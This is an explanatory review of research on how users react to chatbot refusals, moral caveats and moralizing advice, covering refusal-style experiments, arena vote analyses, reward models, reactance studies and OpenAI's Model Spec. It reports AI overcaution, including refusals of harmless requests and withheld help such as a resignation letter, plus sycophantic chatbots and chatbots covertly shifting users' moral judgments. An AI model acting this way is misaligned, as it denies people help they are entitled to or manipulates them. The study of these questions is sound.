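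Comparing a direct refusal with a refusal that gives a reason is more useful for understanding moralizing, because neither gives the user any of the requested information. In the sample wording, the reason is possible harm, which makes it an ethics-based refusal under Li and colleagues' codebook. The refusal with a reason did better than the direct refusal on all seven measures in this analysis, including willingness to use the chatbot again. Mentioning harm therefore doesn't necessarily make a refusal less welcome than giving no reason.

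But saying that information could enable harm is different from telling users they were wrong to ask for it. Zheng and colleagues adapted three of their styles from the earlier study by Wester and colleagues, and none of these clearly matches the opinionated denial, the style nearest to moralizing. Their more detailed experiment therefore left that style out.

### How much does the user's motive matter?

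Zheng and colleagues divided participants into two conditions to separate the effect of the motive from the effect of the reply. In the aligned condition, the chatbots fully answered the questions with benign motives and refused those with malicious ones. In the misaligned condition, they did the reverse. GPT-4o had written the replies without knowing the motive, so a participant playing the humorist and another playing the troublemaker could get identical refusals to the same question, and any difference in their ratings couldn't be due to the wording.

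On average, the motive made almost no difference. It shifted ratings of ethical appropriateness by 0.07 points and accounted for 0.04 percent of their variation, while the style of the reply accounted for 21.9 percent. Zheng and colleagues conclude that developers should focus less on detecting harmful intent and more on writing thoughtful refusals, though they grant that detecting intent still has value.

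Participants did take motive into account, but its effects on their ratings of refusals and full answers nearly cancel out in the average. Adding up the paper's published coefficients for each combination of motive and reply shows that participants with a benign motive found refusals about 0.45 points less appropriate than participants with a malicious motive did, and full answers about 0.3 points more appropriate. For direct refusals, the gap was 1.1 points.

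Zheng and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same analysis, that users with malicious motives react worse to being refused. They rely on individual regression terms, but in this design the motive and the reply together determine the condition, so the regression can't estimate separate effects for all three. The sums of the terms don't have this problem, and they also show that participants with benign motives were about 0.7 points less satisfied with a direct refusal than those with malicious motives. Only partial compliance satisfied the two groups about equally.

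Part of the gap may exist because participants who had innocent questions refused also saw the chatbots help with malicious ones, which could make the refusals more annoying. Still, most of these differences are small compared with the 1.7-point difference in appropriateness between partial compliance and a direct refusal. The style of the reply does seem to matter more than the motive, but the paper goes too far in calling the effect of motive "negligible".

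The paper also reports that the best predictor of satisfaction was how well a reply matched the participant's expectations. This is less informative than it sounds, because participants rated the match themselves in the same survey. Someone who has just marked a reply as disappointing will probably also mark it as not what they expected.

A more basic problem is that participants were only playing roles, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge they couldn't confirm whether people stayed in them. Someone who really wants to hurt another person may react quite differently to a refusal.

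### What models do and what reward models favor

Zheng and colleagues also checked whether models give people the replies they prefer. They tested nine models, all now outdated, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, on their own 45 harmless-looking questions and 440 harmful-looking ones from a test set called CASE-Bench. Each question came with no motive, a benign motive or a malicious one.

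When these models refused, they mostly did so directly or with a reason, and partial compliance was the least common style. The GPT-4 models used direct refusals most, while Claude used redirection most. Newer models don't seem to use partial compliance more, as it was rare in the 2026 study by Li and colleagues, although that study defines the term somewhat differently.

Reward models may explain part of this. Zheng and colleagues scored all five styles with five widely used reward models and with GPT-4o as a judge. Partial compliance often ranked lowest among the refusals, whatever the motive. When the motive was malicious, several of the reward models ranked direct refusal first, although users liked it least. Training with these reward models would steer assistants away from the refusals that users prefer.

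The reward models' rankings also differed. For the harmful-looking questions, two models ranked the full answer first regardless of the motive, while others ranked it lower. How an assistant refuses may therefore depend on which reward model its developer used.

The reward models may be working properly even where they conflict with users' preferences. The researchers define partial compliance as a reply that is "deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete", and a reward model should usually give such a reply a lower score. Users' preferences are also a poor guide in some cases. Participants were more satisfied with a full answer than with any refusal even when they were playing someone with a malicious plan, and a developer can't simply adopt that preference as a goal.

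### Votes on people's own requests

The experiments used questions the researchers chose. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) instead analyzed votes by people who wrote their own requests. The votes come from Chatbot Arena, a website where users send a request to two models and choose the better reply or declare a tie. Pasch kept the 49,938 comparisons in which the user sent only one message.

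He labelled 3,500 replies by hand and used them to train a language model that sorted the rest into five types. Its labels matched his in 88 percent of test cases. In his scheme, a refusal withholds the answer, while a disclaimer is a caveat that comes with an attempted answer. Either can be ethical or technical.

The table's last column shows how much each type lowers a reply's chance of winning compared with an ordinary answer. The figures are adjusted for the models competing, the length of the replies, how closely they followed the request, and the rival reply's type.

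| Type of reply | Sample wording | Won overall | Won against an ordinary answer | Adjusted change in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | "The capital of France is Paris." | 36% | – | – |
| Ethical caveat | "I do not encourage or promote gambling", followed by betting formulas | 38% | 27% | −7.3 points |
| Technical caveat | "I cannot predict the lineup for sure", followed by a likely lineup | 30% | 25% | −9.8 points |
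| Ethical refusal | "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that request." | 8% | 4% | −37.5 points |
| Technical refusal | "I'm sorry I do not have access to real time data" | 16% | 13% | −21.4 points |

The penalty for ethical refusals was thus 16 points larger than for technical ones. Pasch suggests that users see a technical refusal as a limit of the system but an ethical refusal as a judgment of their intent, which they may find moralizing or paternalistic.

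His explanation is plausible, but some refusals in the ethical category contain no moral talk. The sample in the table is one of them. It responds to a question about how to hack a computer, so the reason for refusing is obvious without the model stating it. If many of the ethical refusals are this short, part of their penalty comes from people's dislike of any unexplained refusal.

The answers users miss when a model refuses may also differ in value. Suppose a user asks for the current price of gold. One model refuses because it has no access to live data, and the other makes up a price. The user may sensibly vote for the model that refused. If the user asks for a rude limerick, and one model refuses while the other writes it, the user gets a real limerick to enjoy. An ethical refusal would then lose more votes than a technical one even if nobody minded its tone.

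### When ethical refusals lose fewer votes

Ethical refusals did somewhat better when the request was clearly sensitive. Pasch used OpenAI's moderation tool to check the requests that had received ethical refusals, and it flagged 30 percent of them as potentially harmful. On flagged requests, ethical refusals won 11 percent of comparisons and lost 43 percent. On the rest, which included lighthearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games, they won 7 percent and lost 55 percent.

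Ethical refusals also fared differently by type of harm, winning 17 percent of comparisons on requests flagged for hate, 15 percent on those flagged for illegal activity, and only 5 percent on violent or sexual ones. Some of these groups are small, with 41 requests in the hate category and 42 in the sexual one. Pasch warns against concluding that violent and sexual requests raise no safety concerns, since norms differ between cultures and some platforms have to protect children.

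These results fit the idea that people accept a refusal when it seems proportionate. But the comparison doesn't account for the other model's reply, which may explain some of the apparent tolerance. The other model is also more likely to refuse a plainly harmful request, and a refusal is more likely to win against another refusal than against an answer. Ties were also more common on flagged requests, at 45 percent compared with 38 percent, as one would expect if both models refused more often.

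Pasch also compared refusals by wording, measuring differences in standard deviations, a unit for how much replies typically vary. Ethical refusals that were one standard deviation longer won 9 percentage points more often, while length had no clear effect for technical refusals. Refusals that stayed one standard deviation closer to the subject of the request also won slightly more often, by 1.6 points for ethical refusals and 2.5 for technical ones.

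Longer ethical refusals did better than shorter ones, although one might expect the opposite if users mainly objected to sermons. Longer refusals have more room for moralizing, but also for alternatives and useful information, and a measure of length can't distinguish advice about safer options from reproach. Pasch recommends that refusals give context, reasons or alternatives. The data support saying more than a stock phrase, but they don't show which of these additions users liked.

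### The sermon or the missing answer?

Answers with caveats help separate the effect of moralizing from the effect of being denied an answer, because the user gets both a moral remark and some help. In Pasch's adjusted figures, an ethical caveat lowered the win rate by 7.3 points and a technical caveat lowered it by 9.8, a difference well within the margin of error. So when users got an answer, moral remarks lowered the win rate fairly little, and no more than remarks about technical limits did. Some of the 7.3-point drop may not be due to the moral remark, because some of the answers with caveats were partial, hypothetical or cautious.

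Pasch's data also give a rough idea of how common ethical caveats are in everyday use. His classifier found them in 1,235 of almost 100,000 replies, or 1.2 percent. The models are older than those in the 2026 refusal study, so the rate may have changed. Because so few replies contained caveats, the estimate of how much they lower users' preference for a reply is based on a small part of the data.

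People can strongly dislike a refusal even when it doesn't moralize. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, participants rated false answers as less accurate than true ones, but were still more satisfied with false answers than with refusals. A group that got 18 answers, half of them false, and no refusals had an average satisfaction of 3.38, slightly higher than the 3.21 of a group that got two explained refusals and eight false answers. Participants who prefer definite answers to uncertainty also gave lower overall ratings to systems that refused.

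Zheng and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Participants rated how far each reply complied with the request. Compared with a full answer, this rating was 4.18 points lower for a direct refusal, 3.39 for a refusal with a reason, 3.13 for redirection and 1.34 for partial compliance. In every style, satisfaction fell by roughly 0.8 to 1.1 points for each one-point drop in the compliance rating. People were therefore less satisfied when they thought they had received less help, and tone isn't needed to explain this.

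Participants also seem to have felt more frustrated than hurt. The survey asked separately about frustration, such as annoyance at not getting what one requested, and about being "personally bothered, hurt, or distressed". Direct refusals scored 5.15 for frustration and about 3.5 for distress, while refusals with a reason scored 4.61 and about 3.1. Distress would probably have risen if participants had taken the reasons as personal reproaches. But the questions were so innocent, and the roles so artificial, that participants had little to take personally.

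Tone may still have some effect on these preferences, because how much help people think they got depends partly on the wording. Participants rated a refusal with a reason as 0.79 points more compliant than a direct refusal, though neither answered the question. They also rated the refusal with a reason as more ethically appropriate than redirection, which offers more help. People evidently value a reason even when it doesn't help with their task.

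Researchers would have to give users the same help with and without moral condemnation to learn what effect the condemnation has. No chatbot study, including those from 2026, appears to have done this. Nahar and colleagues kept the help constant, but the reasons they tested concerned information rather than morality. The closest experiment is a scripted robot study by Mott and colleagues, which changed only the wording of the reply, but no participant was denied anything they wanted.

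Even in a careful experiment, it would be hard to vary only the condemnation. "Asking for a fake doctor's note is dishonest" gives a reason for the refusal, while "I can't help with that" does not, so people who preferred the first reply might just like having a reason. It would be fairer to compare the first reply with "I don't write doctor's notes, because an employer would take them as real", which gives much the same reason without calling the request wrong.

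### Choosing a model and trusting it

A user who dislikes being refused can try another assistant. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025), a London School of Economics study, builds an economic model of this choice from votes on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). In the model, users decide whether to make a risky request and which assistant gives the best reply, taking into account that it might refuse.

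Suppose one assistant's answers are worth 10 points to a user, but it refuses 40 percent of risky requests. It then averages 6 points on those requests. A weaker assistant that never refuses and whose answers are worth 7 points would be the better choice for risky requests, but not for ordinary ones.

Kireyev and Vitorino find that proprietary models give better answers and have larger market shares, but also refuse more often, which lets weaker open-source models compete for risky requests. If every model had to follow the same moderation rules, open-source models would lose that advantage, and the market could become more concentrated in favor of proprietary ones. These are estimates from a model of the market, and they concern how often assistants refuse rather than how they word refusals, so the same trade-off would exist even if no assistant moralized.

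A vote for one reply over another also doesn't measure trust. Someone might vote for the model that wrote the rude limerick and still prefer the other one for their child's homework. Nahar and colleagues tested whether people would trust a system's answers more if it sometimes admitted it couldn't answer. Participants rated the answers of a system that refused as no more accurate than those of a system that never did.

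Refusing a dangerous command may have a different effect. Participants in *When Robots Say No* (2025) read short stories in which a person gives a robot an unsafe command. On a seven-point scale, they rated their trust in the robot at 2.84 if it obeyed, 6.11 if it refused out of concern about harm to people, and 6.20 if it refused and proposed a safer alternative. Trust in the robot was higher when it refused, whereas satisfaction with the chatbots was higher when they answered, even when the motive was malicious. Participants also trusted the robot almost as much when it appealed to harm as when it offered a practical alternative. But the commands were plainly unsafe, and the readers had nothing to gain from the robot obeying them.

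## Does moralizing lower trust or provoke people to do the opposite?

Forceful wording makes people angrier and a little harder to persuade, but it doesn't usually drive them to do the opposite. On average, moral appeals help more than they hurt, and chatbots that avoided open reproach have shifted people's moral judgments. The effect of an assistant reproaching someone over a request they really care about is less clear, because none of the chatbot experiments described here tested it.

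### How a threat to freedom turns into resistance

Psychological reactance is the anger and counter-arguing people respond with when they feel something threatens their freedom. The psychologist Brehm proposed the theory in 1966, and Reynolds-Tylus (2019) describes its steps in *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication*.

Reactance is a drive to regain a threatened freedom. A freedom is something a person believes they may do and are able to do, and a threat is anything that makes it harder to exercise, including an attempt at persuasion. Suppose someone asks an assistant for cheap flights to a cousin's wedding and assumes that how they travel is up to them. The assistant threatens that freedom if it lists the flights but adds that flying is irresponsible and that the user must take the train. The more the freedom matters to the user, the stronger the reactance.

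The most direct way to restore the freedom is to do what the message warned against, in this case book the flight. The user may also restore it indirectly by coming to like the idea of flying more, denying that there is any threat, or disparaging the source. Calling the assistant preachy could therefore be a way of restoring freedom as well as a response to feeling judged, and a user who does so might still take the train.

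The theory also implies that people feel reactance only over freedoms they think they have. Someone who asks for a stranger's password probably doesn't feel entitled to it, so a stern refusal does little to threaten their sense of freedom. Moralizing about a harmless request, such as a question about archery, should therefore provoke more reactance than the same words about a harmful one, because the person feels entitled to an answer.

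Brehm doubted that anyone could measure reactance directly, and for many years researchers inferred it from results. If a message failed, they could blame reactance without any independent check. In 2005, Dillard and Shen measured it in two experiments, one on flossing and one on student drinking. They compared four possibilities: that reactance is only anger, that it is only counter-argument, that it is both working separately, or that the two are too intertwined to separate. The last fitted their data best. Rains reached the same conclusion in a 2013 meta-analysis, which combined the results of 20 studies covering 4,942 people.

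In Dillard and Shen's method, people rate from 0 to 4 how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated a message made them feel, and write down what they thought while reading it. Coders set aside feelings and irrelevant remarks, then count the negative thoughts. Researchers usually measure the perceived threat to freedom separately, with statements such as "The message tried to make a decision for me." *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, a trial with 4,013 participants, also used this statement. Researchers need the separate measure because a message can annoy people for other reasons, such as bad grammar. Similarly, a user may be angry about a refusal simply because they want the answer.

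### One caveat in three wordings

Suppose a user wants help with an advertisement for a used laptop whose battery lasts only forty minutes. The assistant writes the advertisement and adds a caveat. These invented versions make the same recommendation for the same reason:

- Controlling: "You must tell buyers about the battery, because they will notice it within a day."
- Suggestive: "You could consider telling buyers about the battery, because they will notice it within a day."
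- Controlling, with the choice handed back: "You must tell buyers about the battery, because they will notice it within a day. But it's your advertisement, and you are free to decide."

Most experiments on controlling language compare wording that leaves people little or no choice with less controlling wording. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), a set of meta-analyses covering 33 studies, found that the more controlling language increased reactance, with an average correlation of .20. Squaring that correlation gives the share of variation in reactance explained by wording, about 4 percent.

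The same meta-analyses found that angrier people were less persuaded (a correlation of −.23), as were people with more negative thoughts (−.18). Controlling language and anger had a correlation of .21. If anger does reduce persuasion, multiplying .21 by −.23 gives a rough estimate of about −.05 for the effect of controlling language through anger. This is small for one message, though a user who sees such caveats every day may react more strongly than someone who reads one in an experiment.

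Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Words that trigger*, combined 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 participants and found broadly the same chain from language to threat, reactance and persuasion. Petrova (2026) reports in *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* that the link between reactance and persuasion was fairly weak, and that results varied widely between studies. The number of forceful features in a message also did not predict how threatened people felt, so a developer can't assume that deleting one "must" from a stern reply will make the user calmer.

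Evidence is mixed on whether it helps to remind people that the choice is theirs. In one study that Reynolds-Tylus reviews, students felt less threatened by a message about exercise if it ended with such a reminder. In another, a similar ending helped with a forceful message about recycling but not with a mild one. In a third, the reminder made no difference to radio advertisements for organ donation, perhaps because it was under ten words long, compared with more than fifty in the earlier studies. Giving people a real choice may work better than reminding them that they have one. People who read about five ways to save energy or water felt less threatened when the message let them pick than when it told them to do all five.

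Giving a reason may also help. *Don't touch that dial*, an experiment on smart thermostats that change their own settings, found that people were angrier when the device gave no justification (1.77 compared with 1.49) and had more negative thoughts about it. The wording also mattered, which suggests that people can show reactance to a household device.

These experiments vary how controlling a message is, and most don't vary whether it makes a moral judgment. "Hiding a fault from a buyer is dishonest" contains no "must", but it might well feel as controlling as an order, because it is hard for the user to disagree without defending dishonesty.

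### Messages that backfired, and messages that didn't

A message backfires if it leaves people further from its recommendation than they would have been without it. An experiment that only compares a forceful message with a gentle one can't show this, because both might be better or worse than no message. For example, adolescents in one study were less inclined to smoke after a mild anti-tobacco message than after an explicit one, but that comparison doesn't show whether the explicit message made them more inclined to smoke than no message would have.

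Messages meant to change behavior do sometimes backfire. The University of Erfurt's *New Study on Reactance in Health Communication* cites various studies in which messages meant to reduce smoking or drinking increased them. Such backfires are a minority, at least among moral messages. *Forced to Face the Truth*, by Frohly, Galbiati and colleagues, drew on more than 400 studies of moral reminders, which governments, companies and charities use to encourage behavior that benefits others. On average the reminders worked, with an effect size of 0.24. If results follow a bell curve, the typical person who got a reminder did better than about 59 percent of those who didn't.

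Yet 12 percent of the studies showed significant backfiring. If reminders had no effect, the usual statistical test would show significant backfiring only about 2.5 percent of the time. So some moral reminders probably do make things worse.

The effect of moral language may depend on the subject. The University of Groningen's *Moral appeals have a behavioral impact* describes another meta-analysis, led by Sylvia Xu, who now plans to compare polarized subjects such as climate policy with less polarized ones such as paying taxes. She suggests that moral language may threaten people's identity when the subject is polarized, but simply remind them of a norm when it is less so. This is still a hypothesis, but if it is right, a moral caveat about flying would be riskier than one about honest accounting.

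People probably also resist more when they value the freedom being threatened. *When Visual Communication Backfires*, a study of environmental appeals in Switzerland, cites a survey in which 81 percent of residents said they would pay more for local and seasonal products, but only 40 percent were willing to give up their car. By Brehm's theory, an appeal to give up cars should meet more resistance than an appeal to buy local vegetables, even if the wording is otherwise the same.

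Making people feel worse doesn't seem to persuade them more. *Guilt Appeals in Persuasive Communication*, a meta-analysis, found that stronger appeals made people feel guiltier (a correlation of .29), but the amount of guilt was not related to how well the appeals worked. Repetition may also do harm. *Examining the boomerang effect in promoting influenza vaccination* found that fatigue with similar messages contributed to reactance, as did the threat to freedom. A moral caveat that seems reasonable the first time could therefore provoke resistance by the twentieth, although the study concerned vaccination campaigns, and nobody appears to have tested an assistant's stock caveats in the same way.

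### Three kinds of compliance and two kinds of trust

"Did the user comply?" can mean several things. Suppose a user wants to skip a family dinner and asks the assistant to write their sister a message claiming to be ill. The assistant declines to write the lie and suggests telling her the truth.

The user accepts the refusal if they give up on the lie. They follow the advice if they tell their sister they would rather stay at home. They stay with the system if they don't rephrase the request to get around the refusal or take it to another assistant. A user can do any of these without the others. They might write the lie themselves and keep using the assistant for everything else, or give up on the lie and go to the dinner. They might also tell their sister the truth and cancel their subscription because the assistant annoyed them.

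Trust should also be divided into trust in competence, the belief that the assistant gives accurate and useful answers, and trust in good intentions, the belief that it is honest and has the user's interests at heart. A lecture could damage only one of these, since a user can think an assistant self-righteous and still rely on its tax calculations. Starr and colleagues' readers made much the same distinction about a robot that gave moral advice.

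Most of the chatbot evidence is about whether people follow advice. None of the experiments described below measured whether people accept a moral refusal. Votes and market estimates suggest that refusals can lead users to choose other models, but they don't suggest that moral wording has this effect.

### Bossy, polite and clumsy feedback

The most direct evidence of reactance to a chatbot's advice comes from Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*. They gave 158 people in the United States two scenarios each, one about a personal matter (diet, sleep or money) and one about society (green travel, saving water or civic participation). In the travel scenario, participants imagined that they had resolved to travel in greener ways but now intended to fly to see a relative. They told this to a chatbot running on GPT-4o, which had instructions to correct them in one of three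 styles:

- Direct: "You should not use a hosepipe," followed by what to do instead.
- Polite: "You might consider taking public transportation," usually with a reason.
- Verbal leakage, in which criticism slips out and the chatbot corrects itself: "Oh, watering with the hose, hmm I mean, you might want to consider" a watering can.

Participants rated the feedback on seven-point scales and described in their own words how it affected their plan. A researcher who didn't know which style each person had seen sorted these descriptions. The table leaves out people who only reconsidered.

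| Style | Anger | Threat to freedom | Persuasiveness | Plan unaffected | Would change plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.45 | 2.75 | 2.62 | 52% | 11% |
| Polite | 1.73 | 2.00 | 3.44 | 27% | 33% |
| Verbal leakage | 2.39 | 2.83 | 3.00 | 40% | 22% |

Direct feedback was the least effective at changing plans, as the theory predicts. Some participants described something close to textbook reactance, including one who wanted to watch television "just to spite the algorithm, even though I knew it was correct." But average anger was low even for direct feedback, and the category for unaffected plans combines spite with indifference. The experiment also had no group without feedback, so it can't show how often the chatbot backfired.

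The direct style was also at a disadvantage because its instructions said it didn't need to give reasons, while the other two styles were free to give them. Cox and colleagues wanted a clear threat to autonomy as a baseline, and they note that participants mostly commented on style. But the thermostat experiment suggests that a missing reason can cause anger by itself, so the difference in reasons may explain part of the gap between direct and polite feedback.

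The scenarios about society come closer to moralizing than personal ones, such as telling someone to eat vegetables. Direct feedback was less persuasive in the societal scenarios (2.39 compared with 2.84) and made people slightly angrier, though the difference in anger could be chance. One participant objected that the chatbot "had no place in pushing me to vote or not." Another seemed to resent the tone but still expected to follow the advice, saying they would probably vote because the chatbot had reminded them that it mattered, not because it had "ordered" them to.

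Implied criticism, as in the verbal leakage style, can annoy people too. This style caused about as much anger as the direct style and more guilt than the polite one, yet participants found it more persuasive than the direct style. Some liked that the chatbot "called out" their choices, as a sarcastic friend might, but one felt shamed and said they would probably not eat after reading it. Some participants also found the polite style bland or patronizing, and one of them had expected the chatbot to say how bad screens are before bed.

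Cox and colleagues did not measure trust with a scale, but participants' comments suggest doubts about both the chatbot's intentions and its competence. Several people who got direct feedback thought the chatbot had "an agenda". One person who got verbal leakage found the wording so odd that they doubted the chatbot was reliable.

### Advice about real money

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) used real money in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* because people don't always do what they say they would. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided in advance how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with GPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The study had 572 participants, including those who gave advice.

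Average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. People said the AI had changed their minds somewhat more than human advisors had, but their donations didn't reflect this.

The team also measured reactance with three statements, rated from 1 to 5:

| Statement | AI advisor | Human advisor |
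|---|---|---|
| The advisor annoyed me | 1.34 | 1.83 |
| The advisor was exaggerating | 1.26 | 1.48 |
| The advisor tried to manipulate me | 1.41 | 1.58 |

The first two differences are statistically significant, but the third isn't. People felt very little reactance to the AI, but it gave them little reason to. Maier and colleagues found that it never openly challenged what participants were doing and affirmed it in 87 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for human advisors.

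The AI's advice was milder than its own choice. When the researchers put the donation decision to the model directly, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, when it named a sum, it suggested £36.70 on average, close to the £35.90 that human advisors suggested. If it had told people that keeping any of the money was selfish, they might have been more annoyed, and they might have given more or less. The study therefore shows that people rarely resent an advisor who goes along with them, but not how they would respond to a reproach.

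Participants rated the AI as more trustworthy than human advisors, by 5.64 to 4.35 on a seven-point scale. The score averages responses to statements about competence, honesty and loyalty, so it can't show which kind of trust accounted for the difference.

### Chatbots that did shift moral judgments

In other experiments, chatbots easily changed people's moral opinions. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) analyzed answers from 1,269 people who took part in May 2023. Participants first read an exchange in which someone asked whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They were then asked whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five people.

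The answer supported or opposed the sacrifice, with or without an argument. The researchers attributed the answer to ChatGPT, which had written it in December 2022, or to an unnamed moral advisor. The table shows how many people then judged it right to push the stranger.

| Source and form of the advice | Advice in favor | Advice against |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, verdict only | 77% | 23% |
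| Moral advisor, with argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, verdict only | 78% | 19% |

The advice made a difference of more than 40 percentage points in every row. Every group received advice, so the figures don't show how far each verdict moved people from what they would otherwise have thought. An earlier study by the same team found a similar gap for ChatGPT, 63 percent versus 25 percent.

People found the advice more plausible when it came with arguments, but they were no more likely to follow it. They also saw less moral authority in ChatGPT than in the moral advisor, yet followed its advice about as often. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people welcome almost any advice that gets them out of a painful dilemma, then justify taking it.

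In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used real conversations and checked later whether the effect had lasted. Fifty-three people in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were, such as a teacher hitting a sleeping student's hand with a ruler, on a scale from 1 to 9. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot for five minutes each. They weren't told that the chatbot would argue for leniency if they had rated the act above 5 and for strictness if they had rated it below 5. After rating four other acts, they chatted about neutral subjects, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

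When the chatbot argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8. Average ratings of the other acts stayed about the same.

These figures need some caution because the chatbot always pushed people toward the middle of the scale, and extreme first ratings tend to become milder on a second try anyway. Teng and colleagues checked for this by grouping the acts in the neutral conversations by first rating. Those ratings did not shift during the session, but over the next two weeks the ones that had started above 5 also drifted down. The immediate effect is therefore better established than the lasting one, at least for leniency. The strictness figures are also less certain because they come from only 26 people.

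The participants also rated how much punishment the wrongdoers deserved. The chatbot shifted these ratings slightly at first, but the overall effect had disappeared two weeks later. People liked the persuading chatbot about as much as the neutral one and found it equally convincing. Teng and colleagues conclude that people didn't notice the attempt to influence them, although ratings of how convincing a chatbot is don't directly measure whether people noticed.

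### Why did people resist some advice and accept other advice?

One possible explanation is that people accept advice they have asked for, though asking for help is evidently not enough to make an order welcome. In the ChatGPT experiment, the advice answered a request for a moral opinion, although participants hadn't made the request themselves. Participants in *Polite But Boring?* were also consulting an assistant about a decision, and many still resisted. A moral caveat is even less likely to be welcome because the user has asked for something else. One participant wrote "I did not need a lesson on spending" after a chatbot commented on a planned purchase.

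The absence of reproach probably matters more. The trolley dilemma concerned a hypothetical stranger, and the acts in the Hong Kong study were other people's. Participants had no fault to admit, so they were more like onlookers than people who had been refused. The persuading chatbot was also instructed to raise ethical considerations through questions, "without judging the user", and to avoid accusations. But in the feedback experiment, the chatbot criticized something the participant had just said they would do.

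It may also be easier to change people's judgments than their conduct. Someone can move a rating by a point without giving anything up, but giving away £20 leaves them with less money. The weaker effect on punishment fits this, since deciding what should happen to a wrongdoer is closer to action. Still, GPT-5.5 did little to encourage generosity, so the unchanged donations don't show that such encouragement would have failed. Frohly and colleagues found that moral reminders from people and institutions change behavior on average, and there is no obvious reason why a chatbot's reminder never could.

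These explanations come from comparing experiments that differ in many ways. A better test would give users a choice that is theirs to make, vary only the assistant's reproach, and record what they do.

A study of moralizing would also have to measure trust and influence separately, because one can change without the other. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss real personal conflicts with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong slightly lowered their trust in its morals and performance, and made them less inclined to use it again. It did not reliably change how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. The banner warned about flattery, so it can't show how moralizing affects trust. But a drop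 in trust after a lecture wouldn't by itself show whether users had ignored the assistant's advice.

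## What should an assistant do when it has a moral concern?

In most everyday cases, an assistant with a moral concern should help, mention any serious consequence the user may have missed, and leave the decision to the user. If it won't help, it should say so without condemning the person who asked. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written rules that roughly match this advice. Experiments support some of it, but part of it depends on a judgment about whose decision it is, which experiments can't settle.

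### OpenAI's rules of October 2025

The Model Spec is a public document that describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. The version dated October 27, 2025 gave each rule a level of authority (OpenAI, 2025). Users couldn't override a root-level rule, but they could change a user-level rule by asking. Even hints from the context could override a guideline, the weakest kind of rule.

One of OpenAI's root-level rules told its model to assume good intentions, not to judge users, and never to refuse unless another rule required it. In one of OpenAI's sample exchanges, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The reply marked as compliant starts with regulation and competition, while the reply marked as a violation says that "addressing ethical concerns" must come first. Another root-level rule barred the model from acting as "an enforcer of laws or morality".

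OpenAI asked for the same restraint when the user really was planning something wrong. The model had to refuse to help with illegal acts, but it could state the likely consequences and suggest alternatives "without being judgmental, condescending, or shaming the user for asking". Even when a user was drawn to violent extremism, the model was supposed to discourage them without lecturing. So OpenAI still wanted the model to warn people, but without reproaching them.

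A reply that moralizes can differ only slightly from one that doesn't. In one example, a user asks whether it's bad that they take fentanyl twice a week. In the violating reply, the model says it "cannot in good conscience" endorse this, then describes the danger. In the compliant reply, it also warns of overdose, and suggests a healthcare provider or a support group. Tosi and Warmke complain that grandstanders make a serious subject partly about themselves, as the model does only in the violating reply, by mentioning its conscience.

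The rules also covered how to refuse. In one example, a user asks how to copy a doctor's signature so that an insurance claim will go through faster. OpenAI counted "Sorry, I can't help with that" as a violation if the reply stopped there. The compliant reply starts with the same words, then offers to help appeal the insurer's decision or find a patient advocate, without mentioning that forgery is wrong. A bare refusal was acceptable for plainly malicious requests, such as how to grow a dangerous pathogen.

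OpenAI also told the model never to ask about a user's intent to decide whether to refuse. GPT-5.2 Instant nearly broke this rule when it ended with a question about archery, although it had already given part of the answer.

Under a separate guideline, the model was supposed to note "briefly and respectfully" when a conversation seemed to conflict with the user's long-term goals, and then accept the user's decision. OpenAI's own example is less restrained than the rule. A user who is sick of their job asks for a resignation letter because they're quitting tomorrow. The compliant reply reminds the user that they are saving for a home and lists other paths to consider, but doesn't include a letter. A reply that simply supplies the letter counts as a violation.

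The goal in that example is at least the user's own, so raising it is easier to justify than raising a moral principle they never expressed. But the user has to ask twice for a letter they are entitled to send. Writing the letter and mentioning the house in one sentence would be more respectful.

### The version of October 2026

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values. The model should be faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, support people's ability to choose for themselves, and take care in its work. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address.

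According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI retired most of its detailed style guidance and wants style to adapt to what people prefer. If that works, someone who finds caveats preachy should see fewer of them. But the model should still approach questions objectively unless someone explicitly asks it to take a side, and Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that it shouldn't tell people what it thinks they want to hear.

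In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with basically the same order of authority. He regrets that OpenAI removed the separate sections where it told the model to love humanity and be curious, because he doesn't think loving humanity is a matter of style.

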